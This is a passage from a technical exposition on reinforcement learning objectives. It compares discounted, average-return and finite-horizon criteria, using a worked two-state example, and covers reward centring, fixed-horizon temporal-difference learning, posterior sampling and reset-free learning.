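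How high $\gamma$ must be depends on details the agent doesn't know. If B paid 2.02 instead of 3, "go" would still have the higher gain, at 1.01 against 1, but the threshold would be 0.98. If B paid 2.002, the threshold would be 0.998. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a threshold that is always sufficient, without any reachability assumption, for MDPs whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) continues this work. These bounds cover the worst case, so they can be far closer to 1 than a particular problem requires.

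### Discounting as a random reset

The connection also runs the other way. A discounted problem is an average-return problem in a slightly different environment. Take any MDP and add one rule: after each step, with probability $1-\gamma$, the environment sends the agent back to a fixed starting state $s_0$. Each life between two resets is then a process with a constant risk of ending, so it lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average and its expected reward is the discounted return $V_\gamma^{\pi}(s_0)$. Dividing reward per life by steps per life gives

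$$g^{\pi}_{\text{reset}} = (1-\gamma)\,V_\gamma^{\pi}(s_0).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and resets to A, "always go" earns 1.42 per step and "always take" earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.4$, frequent resets interrupt so many trips to B that "always go" earns only 0.86, less than "always take". Both rankings match those in the discounted problem.

This equivalence explains why discounting needs no reachability assumption. With resets, the agent can return to $s_0$ from any state, so no state is a permanent trap and every stationary policy has a single gain. But the resets are not part of the real environment, and if that environment contains the trap at C, a discounted agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ still values its future as though it would escape after ten steps on average.

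### The argument that the discount factor drops out

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks. They start with the definition of a discounted optimal policy, which must have the highest value in every state at once. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Realistic problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses *function approximation*, such as a neural network, which can represent only some policies. It may be that none of these is best in every state. Similarly, if a thermostat must use one setting for two rooms, a high setting may suit the bathroom and a low one the bedroom, so neither is best in both. To rank the policies, we have to say how much each state matters.

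For an agent that interacts with its environment forever without resets, a natural choice is to weight the value of each state $s$ by $d_\pi(s)$, the fraction of time the agent spends there under policy $\pi$. We write $J$ for the resulting weighted average.

1. In any state, the value is the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.
2. Average both sides over $d_\pi$. The average reward is the gain. The next state has the same distribution as the current one, because $d_\pi$ describes the long run, so its average value is again $J$.
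3. This gives $J = g^{\pi} + \gamma J$, and therefore

$$J = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, V_\gamma^{\pi}(s) = \frac{g^{\pi}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for all policies, so $\gamma$ does not affect their ranking. Maximizing this weighted value also maximizes the gain, even with $\gamma = 0$.

The result looks impossible at first, given that "take" beats "go" in the two-state example when $\gamma$ is low. The numbers for $\gamma = 0.4$ show what happens:

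| Policy | Value at A | Value at B | Share of time in B | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take | 1.67 | 3.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Always go | 1.43 | 3.57 | 1/2 | 2.5 |

"Take" is better in both states but worse on the weighted average, because "go" puts the agent in the good state half the time. Q-learning compares actions within a state, so with $\gamma = 0.4$ it learns "take" and earns 1 per step instead of 1.5. Naik and colleagues also point out that the identity does not mean that ordinary discounted algorithms maximize the gain.

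The argument assumes stationary policies, fixed dynamics, and long-run visit frequencies that do not depend on the starting state. It covers any discounting scheme whose weights depend only on the delay and have a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic discounting. Most importantly, it assumes that $d_\pi$ is the right weighting.

Weighting by visit frequency is the contested assumption. Weighting by the starting state also gives every policy a single number, so discounted learning can be an optimization problem, despite the title of Naik and colleagues' paper. They reject this option because it puts too much weight on the beginning of a long life, in states the agent may never see again. That objection is good when $\gamma$ is only a convenience, but not when $\gamma$ stands for an interest rate or a real risk of ending, since early rewards then do matter more. *Rethinking the Discount Factor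 in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes further and derives a generalized form of discounting from axioms about rational preference.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* defends discounting on practical grounds, listing three advantages: the theory holds whatever states the agent can reach, the updates are contractions, and a lower $\gamma$ makes estimates less noisy. Naik and colleagues can accept these advantages, because they allow that $\gamma$ may be useful as a setting of the algorithm. Many researchers already seem to treat it that way. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) observe that most leading algorithms maximize a discounted sum, while researchers judge them by total or average reward. They found one consequence of this mismatch on a simulated swimming robot, where a standard discounted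 algorithm could solve the task after careful tuning of $\gamma$, but the result was very sensitive to the value chosen.

### Reward centring

High values of $\gamma$ make learning slow and unstable, even though they seem best when $\gamma$ is a setting of the algorithm. The expansion of the discounted value shows one reason. At $\gamma = 0.99$, "always go" has a value of 149.25 at A and 150.75 at B. The agent has to learn a constant of 150, irrelevant to its choices, before it can detect the difference of 1.5 that matters.

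In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) remove the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. The centred values in the example are about −0.75 and 0.75, and they barely change as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards. But this measures the agent's actual behaviour, including its experiments, and not the policy it is trying to evaluate. In one test on a row of seven states, the policy under evaluation had an average reward of 0.25, while the agent's behaviour favoured the more rewarding end. The running average settled near 0.5. A better method uses the surprise in each Q-learning update:

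$$\delta = r - \bar R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and moves both $Q(s,a)$ and the estimate $\bar R$ in proportion to $\delta$. At $\gamma = 1$ this becomes an average-return method similar to R-learning.

Naik and colleagues tested reward centring on a queue where the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 as servers become free. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse at high discount factors, and its typical value estimates grew to 268 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,434 at 0.999. With centring, the estimates stayed around 0.5 or below, and performance held up even at $\gamma = 1$. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards changed how fast ordinary Q-learning learned, but had little effect on the centred version. Wan and colleagues also report gains from centring with deep networks.

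Centring makes the discounted problem easier to learn without changing its solution, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.4$ will still choose "take". The method depends on the task having no end. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry, but centring changes every reward to 0, so the robot no longer has a reason to move.

### Solving one problem through the other

The expansion suggests a way to maximize the gain: solve a discounted problem with a suitable $\gamma$. Hong and Tewari use a result that bounds the error. If $\text{sp}(h^*)$ is the *span* of the optimal bias, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, then in every state

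$$\big|(1-\gamma)V_\gamma^*(s) - g^*\big| \le (1-\gamma)\,\text{sp}(h^*).$$

The span is 1.5 in the two-state example, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the rescaled discounted value must lie within 0.15 of the gain. The two differ by 0.08.

Hong and Tewari apply this to problems with very many states, where the rewards and transitions depend linearly on a limited number of known features. They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward the agent loses over $T$ steps compared with earning $g^*$ at each step. Their algorithm caps high value estimates to keep all the estimates within a range based on the span. An earlier method did the same, but had to find the lowest value among all states. Theirs searches only the states the agent has visited, so the computation no longer grows with the number of states. Regret still grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the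 average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

To solve the problem through a discounted one, the agent needs to know the span or an upper bound on it. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) shows that, for weakly communicating MDPs with a known bound on the span, this approach needs the fewest samples possible, up to a constant factor. Working directly with the average return doesn't require knowing the span, but its guarantee depends on the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another. With rewards between 0 and 1, the diameter is at least as large as the span and can be much larger.

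### Finding a good policy in a single run

Many such results assume that the learner can sample any action in any state on request. An agent in one unbroken run has to travel to a state before it can try anything there. Wang (2026), in *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory*, proved that in many cases the agent needs no more experience despite this restriction.

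The agent acts in a communicating MDP with $S$ states, $A$ actions and diameter $D$. It knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities, and it is never reset. It must eventually stop and choose a stationary policy whose gain is, with high probability, within $\varepsilon$ of the best from every state. Earlier bounds on the number of steps contained a term of order $SAD^2/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Wang reduces this to at most $SAD/\varepsilon^2$, plus a number of start-up steps that does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the main term falls from 80 million to 4 million.

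The saving comes from collecting less data about states that are hard to reach. If the agent naturally spends 1% of its time in some state, collecting half its data there would take about 50 steps per useful sample. But a state that is hard to reach under any policy has little influence on the gain, so rougher estimates for it are good enough. Wang's agent first explores, favouring actions it has rarely tried, and records how often it managed to try each one. It then collects fresh data in those proportions and uses it to calculate a lower limit on the gain of its proposed policy and an upper limit on the best possible gain. It stops when the two are within $\varepsilon$, and otherwise tries again with a larger budget.

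Wang also proved a matching lower bound for learners that can sample anything on request. The two settings therefore require the same order of experience in the worst case if $\varepsilon$ is small enough or each action has at most two possible next states. The question is open outside those conditions.

This is a continuing task with an infinite horizon, but the agent's learning ends at a definite step. Once it has chosen a policy, it can follow it forever and lose at most $\varepsilon$ per step.

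### Finite stretches and fixed rules

Wang counts the steps before the agent stops, but not the reward it loses during them. The gain doesn't reflect that loss either, so it rewards an agent for learning eventually but not for learning quickly. In the two-state example, an agent that takes for the first million steps and goes from then on loses about 500,000 in reward, but its gain is 1.5, the same as that of an agent that goes from the start. Likewise, a thermostat can have a perfect gain even if it leaves its house freezing for ten years while it learns.

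Regret does measure this lost reward. The slow agent's regret is about 500,000, however long it runs afterwards. But this kind of regret uses the best gain under one set of rules as its benchmark, and a changing environment needs a benchmark that changes too, as in *dynamic regret*.

The gain may not exist when the rules change. Suppose the path from A to B alternates between open and closed, with each period ten times as long as the one before. Even if an agent always acts optimally, earning 1.5 per step in open periods and 1 in closed ones, its running average swings between about 1.45 and 1.05 forever, so it has no limit and the agent has no gain. Adding the time to the state does not help, because the agent can never return to an earlier time, so reachability is lost.

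A single permanent change causes a milder problem. If the path closes for good at step 100, only the period after the closure affects the gain, and "always go" goes from being the best policy to having a gain of 0. An R-learning agent with a constant $\beta$ can follow the change. Suppose the path closes after 10,000 steps with an average reward of 1.5, and the agent switches to "take". After 10,000 more steps, a plain average of all its rewards would still be 1.25, whereas an average that moves 1% of the way towards each new reward would be close to 1 within a few hundred steps of the switch. But an up-to-date estimate of the gain only helps the agent solve the optimality equation for the current rules, as if they were permanent.

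## Why these methods do not carry over to a fixed finite horizon

Discounted and average-return methods both look for one policy that the agent can follow forever. If the task ends after a known number of steps, the best action in a state can depend on how many steps remain, even when the rules of the environment never change. For a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, the objective is the plain expected total

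$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big].$$

There is no need for a discount factor, because a sum of $T$ bounded rewards is always finite.

### Working backwards from the end

Let $V_n(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$ with $n$ steps left. With no steps left the agent can earn nothing more, so $V_0(s) = 0$. For $n \ge 1$,

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{n-1}(s') \Big].$$

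*Backward induction* solves these equations starting from the last step. Each $V_n$ depends only on $V_{n-1}$, so $T$ rounds give the exact answer. Chen and colleagues use a more general version in which $P$ and $r$ may also differ from step to step. For the two-state example, the results are:

| Steps left | Best total from A | Best total from B | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | take |
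| 2 | 3 | 4 | go |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | either |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | go |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | either |

Value iteration produced these same totals for the average return, where their failure to converge was a problem. With a fixed finite horizon, they don't need to converge, because each row is the finished solution for one horizon.

When the agent is in A with one step left, it must choose "take", because the task would end before going to B produced any reward. But "always go" maximizes the average return, and it also maximizes the discounted return for every $\gamma$ above $1/2$. Lowering $\gamma$ below $1/2$ does not help, because the discounted return is then maximized by "always take", which collects only 4 over four steps when 6 is available.

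Over three steps from A, "always take" earns 3 and "always go" earns $0 + 3 + 0 = 3$. The optimum is 4, from one "take" and one complete trip to B, in either order. A stationary policy that goes with probability $p$ recovers part of the difference, earning $3 + p - p^3$, which is at most about 3.38.

### The best action depends on the time left

*Queue of Cars*, a small problem designed by Pardo and colleagues, shows the same effect in a more realistic setting. A driver is stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from an exit, and earns a reward only for reaching it in time. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 50%. Overtaking does so with probability 80%, but carries a 10% risk of a collision that ends the episode. In the same slot, the driver should stay in the queue if there is plenty of time left and overtake if there is little. Agents that could see the remaining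 time learned to do this, while agents without that information learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each slot.

The optimal policy often stays constant until the deadline is near. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses backward induction, divides a finite-horizon policy into a stationary phase and a time-dependent phase near the end. The two-state example fits this description if the agent goes whenever the two actions tie, because it then goes at every opportunity until the last step, when it takes.

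### How much a stationary policy can lose

In the two-state example, "always go" never loses more than 1 in total. The loss can be far more serious in other problems. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) gives an example with a horizon of $H$ steps. In the starting state, the agent can stay for a reward of $1/H$ or leave for a reward of 1. Once it leaves, it cannot return and earns nothing more.

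The best plan is to stay for $H-1$ steps and leave at the last one, which earns $(H-1)/H + 1 = 2 - 1/H$. A policy that always stays earns $H \times 1/H = 1$, and a policy that leaves at once also earns 1. Both deterministic stationary policies therefore lose almost half the available reward, and this fraction doesn't shrink as $H$ grows. Leaving at random is somewhat better. For large $H$, the best stationary policy leaves with a probability of about $1.8/H$ at each step and earns about 1.3.

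In an example from Pardo and colleagues, waiting gives a reward of 0, while jumping gives 1 but lands the agent in a trap where it receives −1 at every later step. An agent that knows how many steps remain waits until the last step and then jumps, for a total of 1. If the episode has three or more steps, no stationary policy has an expected total above 0.

### There is no single set of values to learn

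Infinite-horizon methods look for one set of values that stays the same over time. With a deadline, the value of "go" in A is 0 with one step left, 3 with two steps left and 4 with three. A Q-learning agent without a clock has one table entry for all three cases. The entry drifts towards a mixture of the three values, in proportions that depend on how many steps are left when the agent tries "go".

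This can spoil learning even when a stationary policy would be optimal. Pardo and colleagues tested Q-learning on a grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, episodes lasted three steps, and the agent started in a random cell. When the agent starts too far away to reach either goal, it should stay where it is. The agent failed to learn this rule without a clock, even though following the rule doesn't require one. Updates from early in an episode passed value from cell to cell, until the agent overestimated the value of cells that were out of reach of a goal. It then always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time and moving only reduced its total reward.

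Neural networks have the same difficulty. Pardo and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. The extra input improved performance and stability. At $\gamma = 0.99$, agents without it often did as well at first but then stopped improving. This is probably because agents reach the time limit more often as they improve, so they see more cases where similar states lead to very different returns. At $\gamma = 1$, learning without the time input often broke down completely.

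### When the ending hardly matters

No finite stretch of rewards affects the average return, so the average return does not account for how the process ends. In *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2020) count this insensitivity to transient behaviour as an advantage. With a fixed deadline it causes error, but the error is bounded.

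The average-return optimality equation implies that, for every state and action,

$$r(s,a) \le g^* + h(s) - \mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a],$$

with equality for the actions that attain the maximum in it. Now add this up over $T$ steps. Each intermediate bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\Big] \le T g^* + h(s_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(s_T)].$$

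Wei and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that no policy can have a gain above $g^*$. At a finite $T$, it also shows how far the best total can be from $T$ times the gain. The two bias terms together cannot exceed the span of the bias. The policy that always picks the maximizing actions attains equality, which limits the difference in the other direction. Therefore

$$|V_T(s) - T g^*| \le \text{sp}(h^*).$$

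By the same argument, an agent that follows this policy loses at most $\text{sp}(h^*)$ in total compared with the finite-horizon optimum, however large $T$ is.

The term $h(s_T)$ is the value the agent leaves uncollected when the task ends. In the two-state example with $T = 3$, "always go" finishes in B and leaves 1.5 uncollected, so it earns $4.5 - 1.5 = 3$. The optimal agent uses "take" once, which loses 0.5, and finishes in A, so it earns $4.5 - 0.5 = 4$. "Always go" earns 1 less than the optimum for every odd $T$ and matches it for every even $T$. The difference is a quarter of the optimal total at $T = 3$, but less than 1% at $T = 101$, where the optimum is 151.

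For the thermostat in the hall with a demolition date, $h(s_T)$ includes the heat stored in the walls at demolition. In January the thermostat can safely ignore the date. On the last afternoon it should stop heating a little early, but failing to do so wastes at most roughly the value of that heat.

The bound requires the best gain to be the same from every state. Li and colleagues' example violates this, since staying has a gain of $1/H$ and there is no reward after leaving. A policy with the best gain stays forever and never collects the reward of 1. The span also has to be small compared with $T$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span is at most the diameter, so the loss per step is small once the horizon is many times longer than the time needed to travel between states.

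### Fictitious discounting

Many algorithms for finite episodes nevertheless use a stationary policy and a discount factor that is not part of the task. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2021) explain in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that discounting makes estimates less noisy and that a stationary policy takes less computation than a separate policy for every step. They also prove the first guarantees for this approach in finite-horizon problems.

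Their results concern *policy gradient* methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that seems to raise its return. The usual version discounts the rewards that follow each action, but weights early and late actions in the episode equally. Guo and colleagues propose a version that also multiplies the contribution of the action at step $h$ by $\gamma^h$, so that it consistently solves a discounted problem.

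Some error remains in both versions however long training lasts. If $\gamma = 1 - H^{-\sigma}$ for some $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, the effective horizon is $H^\sigma$ steps. The bound on the remaining error, measured in reward per step, shrinks as $H^{-\sigma/2}$ for the usual version and as $H^{-\sigma}$ for the doubly discounted one. With $H = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, the discount factor is 0.99 and the two rates are 0.1 and 0.01, before multiplying by constants that depend on the environment.

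These bounds are upper limits on the error, and their constants can be large, so they don't prove that the second version performs better in practice. The proofs also assume that every deterministic stationary policy keeps visiting all states without falling into a regular cycle. The two-state example violates both conditions, because "always take" never visits B and "always go" alternates between the states. Still, the results agree with the span argument that a stationary policy can come close to the optimum per step in a long episode, but not necessarily in a short one.

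### Giving the agent a clock

The direct fix is to add the time step to the state, as with changing rules. With a fixed horizon, the enlarged problem stays finite. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, describe it as an ordinary MDP with $H$ copies of each state, one for each time step. Each step leads to the next set of copies, and a reset leads back to the first.

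If every episode has the same length, counting the steps taken so far works as well as counting the steps left. Pardo and colleagues recommend counting the steps left because this also works when the length varies. With a neural network, the fix can be as simple as adding the count as one extra input.

*Finite-horizon Q-learning* keeps a separate table for each step of the episode. If the agent takes $a$ in $s$ at step $h$, receives $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the update is

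$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a')\Big].$$

After the final step, $Q$ is zero or a fixed final payoff, so the targets for the last step's table contain no estimates and that table can converge first. The table before it then has a stable target, and so on back to the first step. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the method does not need a discount factor below 1 to converge.

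*Finite Horizon Q-learning* (VP and Bhatnagar, 2022) proves that the Q-value tables converge to the optimal values with probability 1, even when the rules differ between steps. In the proof, each round of learning updates every state and action at every step with a fresh sample.

Chen and Allen's theory of varying discount factors also covers a finite horizon. Setting the factor to 0 after step $T$ removes all later rewards from the objective, and the earlier factors can then be 1.

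### Fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning

When the rules are the same at every step, the agent can make better use of its experience. A move from A to B is equally informative whether the agent has three steps left or thirty. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, use each observed move to update the estimates for all horizons at once:

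$$V^h(s) \leftarrow V^h(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V^{h-1}(s') - V^h(s)\big], \qquad V^0(s) = 0.$$

This is a form of *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects an estimate by comparing it with the reward received plus the estimate for the next state. $V^h$ predicts the rewards over the next $h$ steps under a given policy. A Q-learning version estimates the value of each action in a state and takes the best one for each horizon.

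De Asis and colleagues developed the method mainly to make learning more stable. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the target for a value function is computed partly from that same value function. If the agent uses function approximation and learns from data that a different policy generated, an error can feed back into itself and grow without limit. Fixed horizons remove this feedback loop because $V^h$ depends only on $V^{h-1}$, and the chain ends at horizon zero. They prove convergence for linear approximation under additional assumptions, including that the agent gathers data with a fixed policy and that estimates for shorter horizons are already closer to their final values than those for longer horizons.

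The computation per step grows with the horizon. For predictions about a given policy, an agent can reduce this work by adding up $n$ real rewards before using an estimate, so it needs estimates for only every $n$-th horizon. With a horizon of 100 and $n = 10$, this reduces the operations per step from 100 to 19. The method doesn't carry over directly to choosing actions, because the agent then needs to know the best action for every horizon in between.

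An agent with a deadline counts down through these values, using those for $H$ steps, then $H-1$, and so on. An agent in an endless task can instead use the values for $H$ steps every time, as though the deadline kept moving away. De Asis and colleagues also use the method this way, to approximate an infinite horizon. If no reward is larger than $R$ in size, the discounted total reward of any given policy over $h$ steps differs from its endless total by at most $\gamma^h R/(1-\gamma)$. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a horizon of 50 steps, this bound is about 0.15, while the values are around 15.

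Without discounting, a moving deadline can lead to procrastination. Suppose an agent in A always plans three steps ahead. "Take" and "go" tie at 4, because the agent can take now and still fit in a trip to B. If it breaks the tie by taking, it faces the same tie at the next step. It can keep taking forever, always planning a trip it never starts, and earn 1 per step instead of 1.5. An agent that counts down to a fixed deadline would have to leave for B at the next step.

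### How much data the clock requires

A separate set of rules for each step gives the agent more to learn. Chen and colleagues compare the two cases for a learner that can request samples of any state and action, with rewards between 0 and 1. To find a policy whose expected total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the number of samples needed is, apart from logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for } H \text{ steps with different dynamics,} \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for a discounted problem,}$$

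where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. If we match the horizon $H$ to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, the difference is one factor of $H$. At 100 steps, the finite-horizon learner needs about 100 times as many samples. Neither figure can be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

The extra factor comes from the changing dynamics, not from the deadline. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data across steps and use backward induction to work out how its actions should depend on the time left. Li and colleagues proved that the number of episodes needed then doesn't have to grow with $H$, as long as the total reward per episode is at most 1. Each episode supplies $H$ observations, so longer episodes contain more data. The bound they proved, however, grows exponentially with the number of states.

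*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on this. Its algorithm has regret of at most about $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$ over $K$ episodes, with no dependence on $H$. The first term matches the best possible rate for problems with one decision per episode.

The main obstacle was that the optimal values depend on the time left, even though the environment's rules do not. One estimate of the transition probabilities therefore has to be accurate enough for $H$ different value functions. But when rewards are never negative, the best total never decreases as the time left increases, as the rising columns of the two-state table show. After rounding, many of the $H$ value functions become identical, and the number of distinct ones has a bound that does not depend on $H$.

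This result concerns very large amounts of data. With 10 states and 2 actions, the second term is 800 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term exceeds it only after about $3 \times 10^{16}$ episodes.

### Repeated episodes and a single run

"Finite horizon" can describe two learning problems. In one, the agent plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, so it reaches each step $K$ times. In the other, it has a single run of $T$ steps and reaches each step once. Backward induction gives the optimal policy in both cases if the agent knows the transition and reward functions. Finite-horizon Q-learning with a separate Q-table for each step works only in the first case, because in a single run each table receives at most one update.

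An agent with only a single run can still plan for its end if the rules stay the same. The thermostat in the condemned hall can learn how the building loses heat during the winter and use backward induction to plan its final days. It needs no data from the last hour before a demolition, because the physics of that hour are the same as on any other day. The agent could also use the fixed-horizon updates to learn about every horizon from each move.

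If the rules change arbitrarily from step to step, neither approach works in a single run. Learning then requires some limit on how much the rules change.

### Using episodic methods without episodes

A method designed for episodes can also fail in a continuing task. Resets make learning easier because they undo mistakes. As Wei and colleagues point out, an agent in an episodic task can always reduce its average regret towards zero. Without resets, a trap such as state C can prevent this.

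In *posterior sampling*, the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and updates it with experience. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse a version for repeated episodes of known length $\tau$. At the start of each episode, the agent draws an environment from its current distribution, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. The expected regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

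In a continuing task, the designer must decide when the agent draws a new environment. A fixed interval sometimes has a natural length, such as a day for a power plant, but Osband and Van Roy list three problems with fixed intervals. If the intervals are too short, the agent may never discover a policy whose rewards take a long time to arrive. If they are too long, the agent keeps following bad policies after it has enough data to tell that they are bad. Each change of policy can also lose some reward, so changing at a constant rate can cause regret that grows in proportion to time.

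Other algorithms avoid the third problem by making the intervals grow. A common rule starts a new interval when the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles. This works for *optimistic* algorithms, which plan for the most favourable environment consistent with the data. An earlier proof for posterior sampling used the same idea, but Osband and Van Roy found an error in the proof.

The analysis of posterior sampling relies on the sampled environment and the true one having the same probability distribution, given the data at the start of an interval. Their best gains are therefore equal on average. But if events during the interval determine its length, the length depends on the true environment, so the two gains can give different totals over the interval even though their averages at the start are equal.

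Osband and Van Roy show this with an environment that has one state and one action. The reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. An interval ends at the first reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps.

- If the true reward is 1, the first interval lasts one step, and the agent then knows the truth. Half the time it had sampled 0, which is an error of 1 for one step.
- If the true reward is 0, the interval lasts 1,000 steps. Half the time the agent had sampled 1, which is an error of 1 in the opposite direction for all 1,000 steps.

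Each of the two errors has probability $1/4$, so on average the sampled total is too high by $250 - 0.25 = 249.75$. The faulty proof treats this difference as zero. If the interval ended at the first reward of 0, the sampled total would be too low by the same amount, and the proof would underestimate the regret. The example shows a flaw in the proof, but it doesn't show that the algorithm performs badly. Osband and Van Roy say that the algorithm seems to do well in practice, and they suggest treating the theorem as a conjecture.

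Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022), in *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, repair the method by making the interval lengths random. At each step, the agent draws a new environment with probability $1-\gamma$, regardless of what has happened so far. The length of an interval therefore carries no information about the true environment, which restores the symmetry. Because an interval is equally likely to end at every step, the agent plans with the discount factor $\gamma$.

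For a run of $T$ steps, $\gamma$ is set to $1 - \sqrt{SA/T}$. With $S = 10$ states, $A = 2$ actions and $T = 200{,}000$ steps, this gives $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent samples a new environment about once every 100 steps. If $\gamma$ were constant, the loss per step would not shrink to zero as runs got longer, so $\gamma$ has to rise with the length of the run.

The regret bound is again of order $\tau S\sqrt{AT}$, but $\tau$ is now an upper bound on the *reward averaging time* instead of the length of an episode. The reward averaging time is the largest amount by which the optimal policy's total reward can differ from its gain times the number of steps. In the two-state example it is 1.5, the same as the span of the bias.

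Xu and colleagues describe an earlier repair that has a similar guarantee but relies on counting visits to each state and action. Counting is impractical in very large environments, where an agent may rarely see the same state twice. The random rule needs no counts, and agents with neural networks can also use it.

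## Learning without resets

Xu and colleagues' random intervals determine when an agent plans again, but the agent still has to gather useful experience, and resets make that easier. They keep the agent near the starting states, so it has fewer situations to learn about. They also take it out of bad states that it may not know how to leave. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) note in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* that falling down is easier than getting back up. And because every trial starts in the same way, the agent can repeatedly try different actions from the same state and compare the returns (total rewards).

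In the two-state example, an agent that tries "leave" once gets trapped at C and, without resets, loses 1.5 in reward per step forever. If a reset returns the agent to A with probability 0.001 at each step, it loses about 1,500 in total on average.

Outside a simulator, a reset usually requires a person or special equipment, and some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate Android phones. A full reset of a phone takes several minutes, so between tasks the phone is usually just returned to its home screen. Even a full reset would not remove a post the agent published on social media.

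### Autonomous reinforcement learning and its two scores

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this problem. The environment draws a starting state once, and the agent interacts with it from there. At each step $t$, the learning algorithm outputs an action $a_t$ and a policy $\pi_t$, its current best guess at the optimal policy. The action need not come from $\pi_t$, so the agent can practise in ways that $\pi_t$ would avoid.

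The *deployment score* measures how well the guesses would perform from a fresh start. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of $\pi$ from a starting state, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy by this measure, the score is

$$\mathbb{D} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big( J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \big),$$

and lower is better. The agent doesn't learn from these test runs. The *continuing score* ignores the guesses and measures the reward per step that the agent collects over its lifetime:

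$$\mathbb{C} = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The two scores can favour different behaviour. Suppose a robot is learning to close a door and gets reward only while the door is closed. To maximise the continuing score, it should close the door once and leave it closed, but to practise, it has to open the door again. Sharma and colleagues saw this conflict in a simulated task where a gripper moves a mug to a marked place. An ordinary algorithm had the highest average reward during training, 0.012 per step, but its final policy scored only 0.32 out of 1 from a fresh start. A method that alternated between doing and undoing the task averaged 0.005 per step during training, and its final policy scored 0.94.

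The continuing score suits a robot that learns on the job, such as one that keeps a house clean, while the deployment score suits a robot that practises first and works later. The continuing score is defined as the gain of the whole learning process, so it has the weakness described earlier that no finite period of slow learning affects it. In their experiments, Sharma and colleagues instead averaged the reward over a fixed training budget, which penalizes slow learning.

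The formalism also allows occasional resets. If an outside intervention happens with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, the transition dynamics become

$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, a) = (1-\epsilon)\,P(s' \mid s, a) + \epsilon\,\rho(s').$$

This is the same construction that turned a discounted problem into an average-return one, with $\epsilon$ in place of $1-\gamma$, except that here the resets actually happen, on average every $1/\epsilon$ steps. Typical episodic experiments reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which can mean every few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably intervene every few hours or days, or about every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

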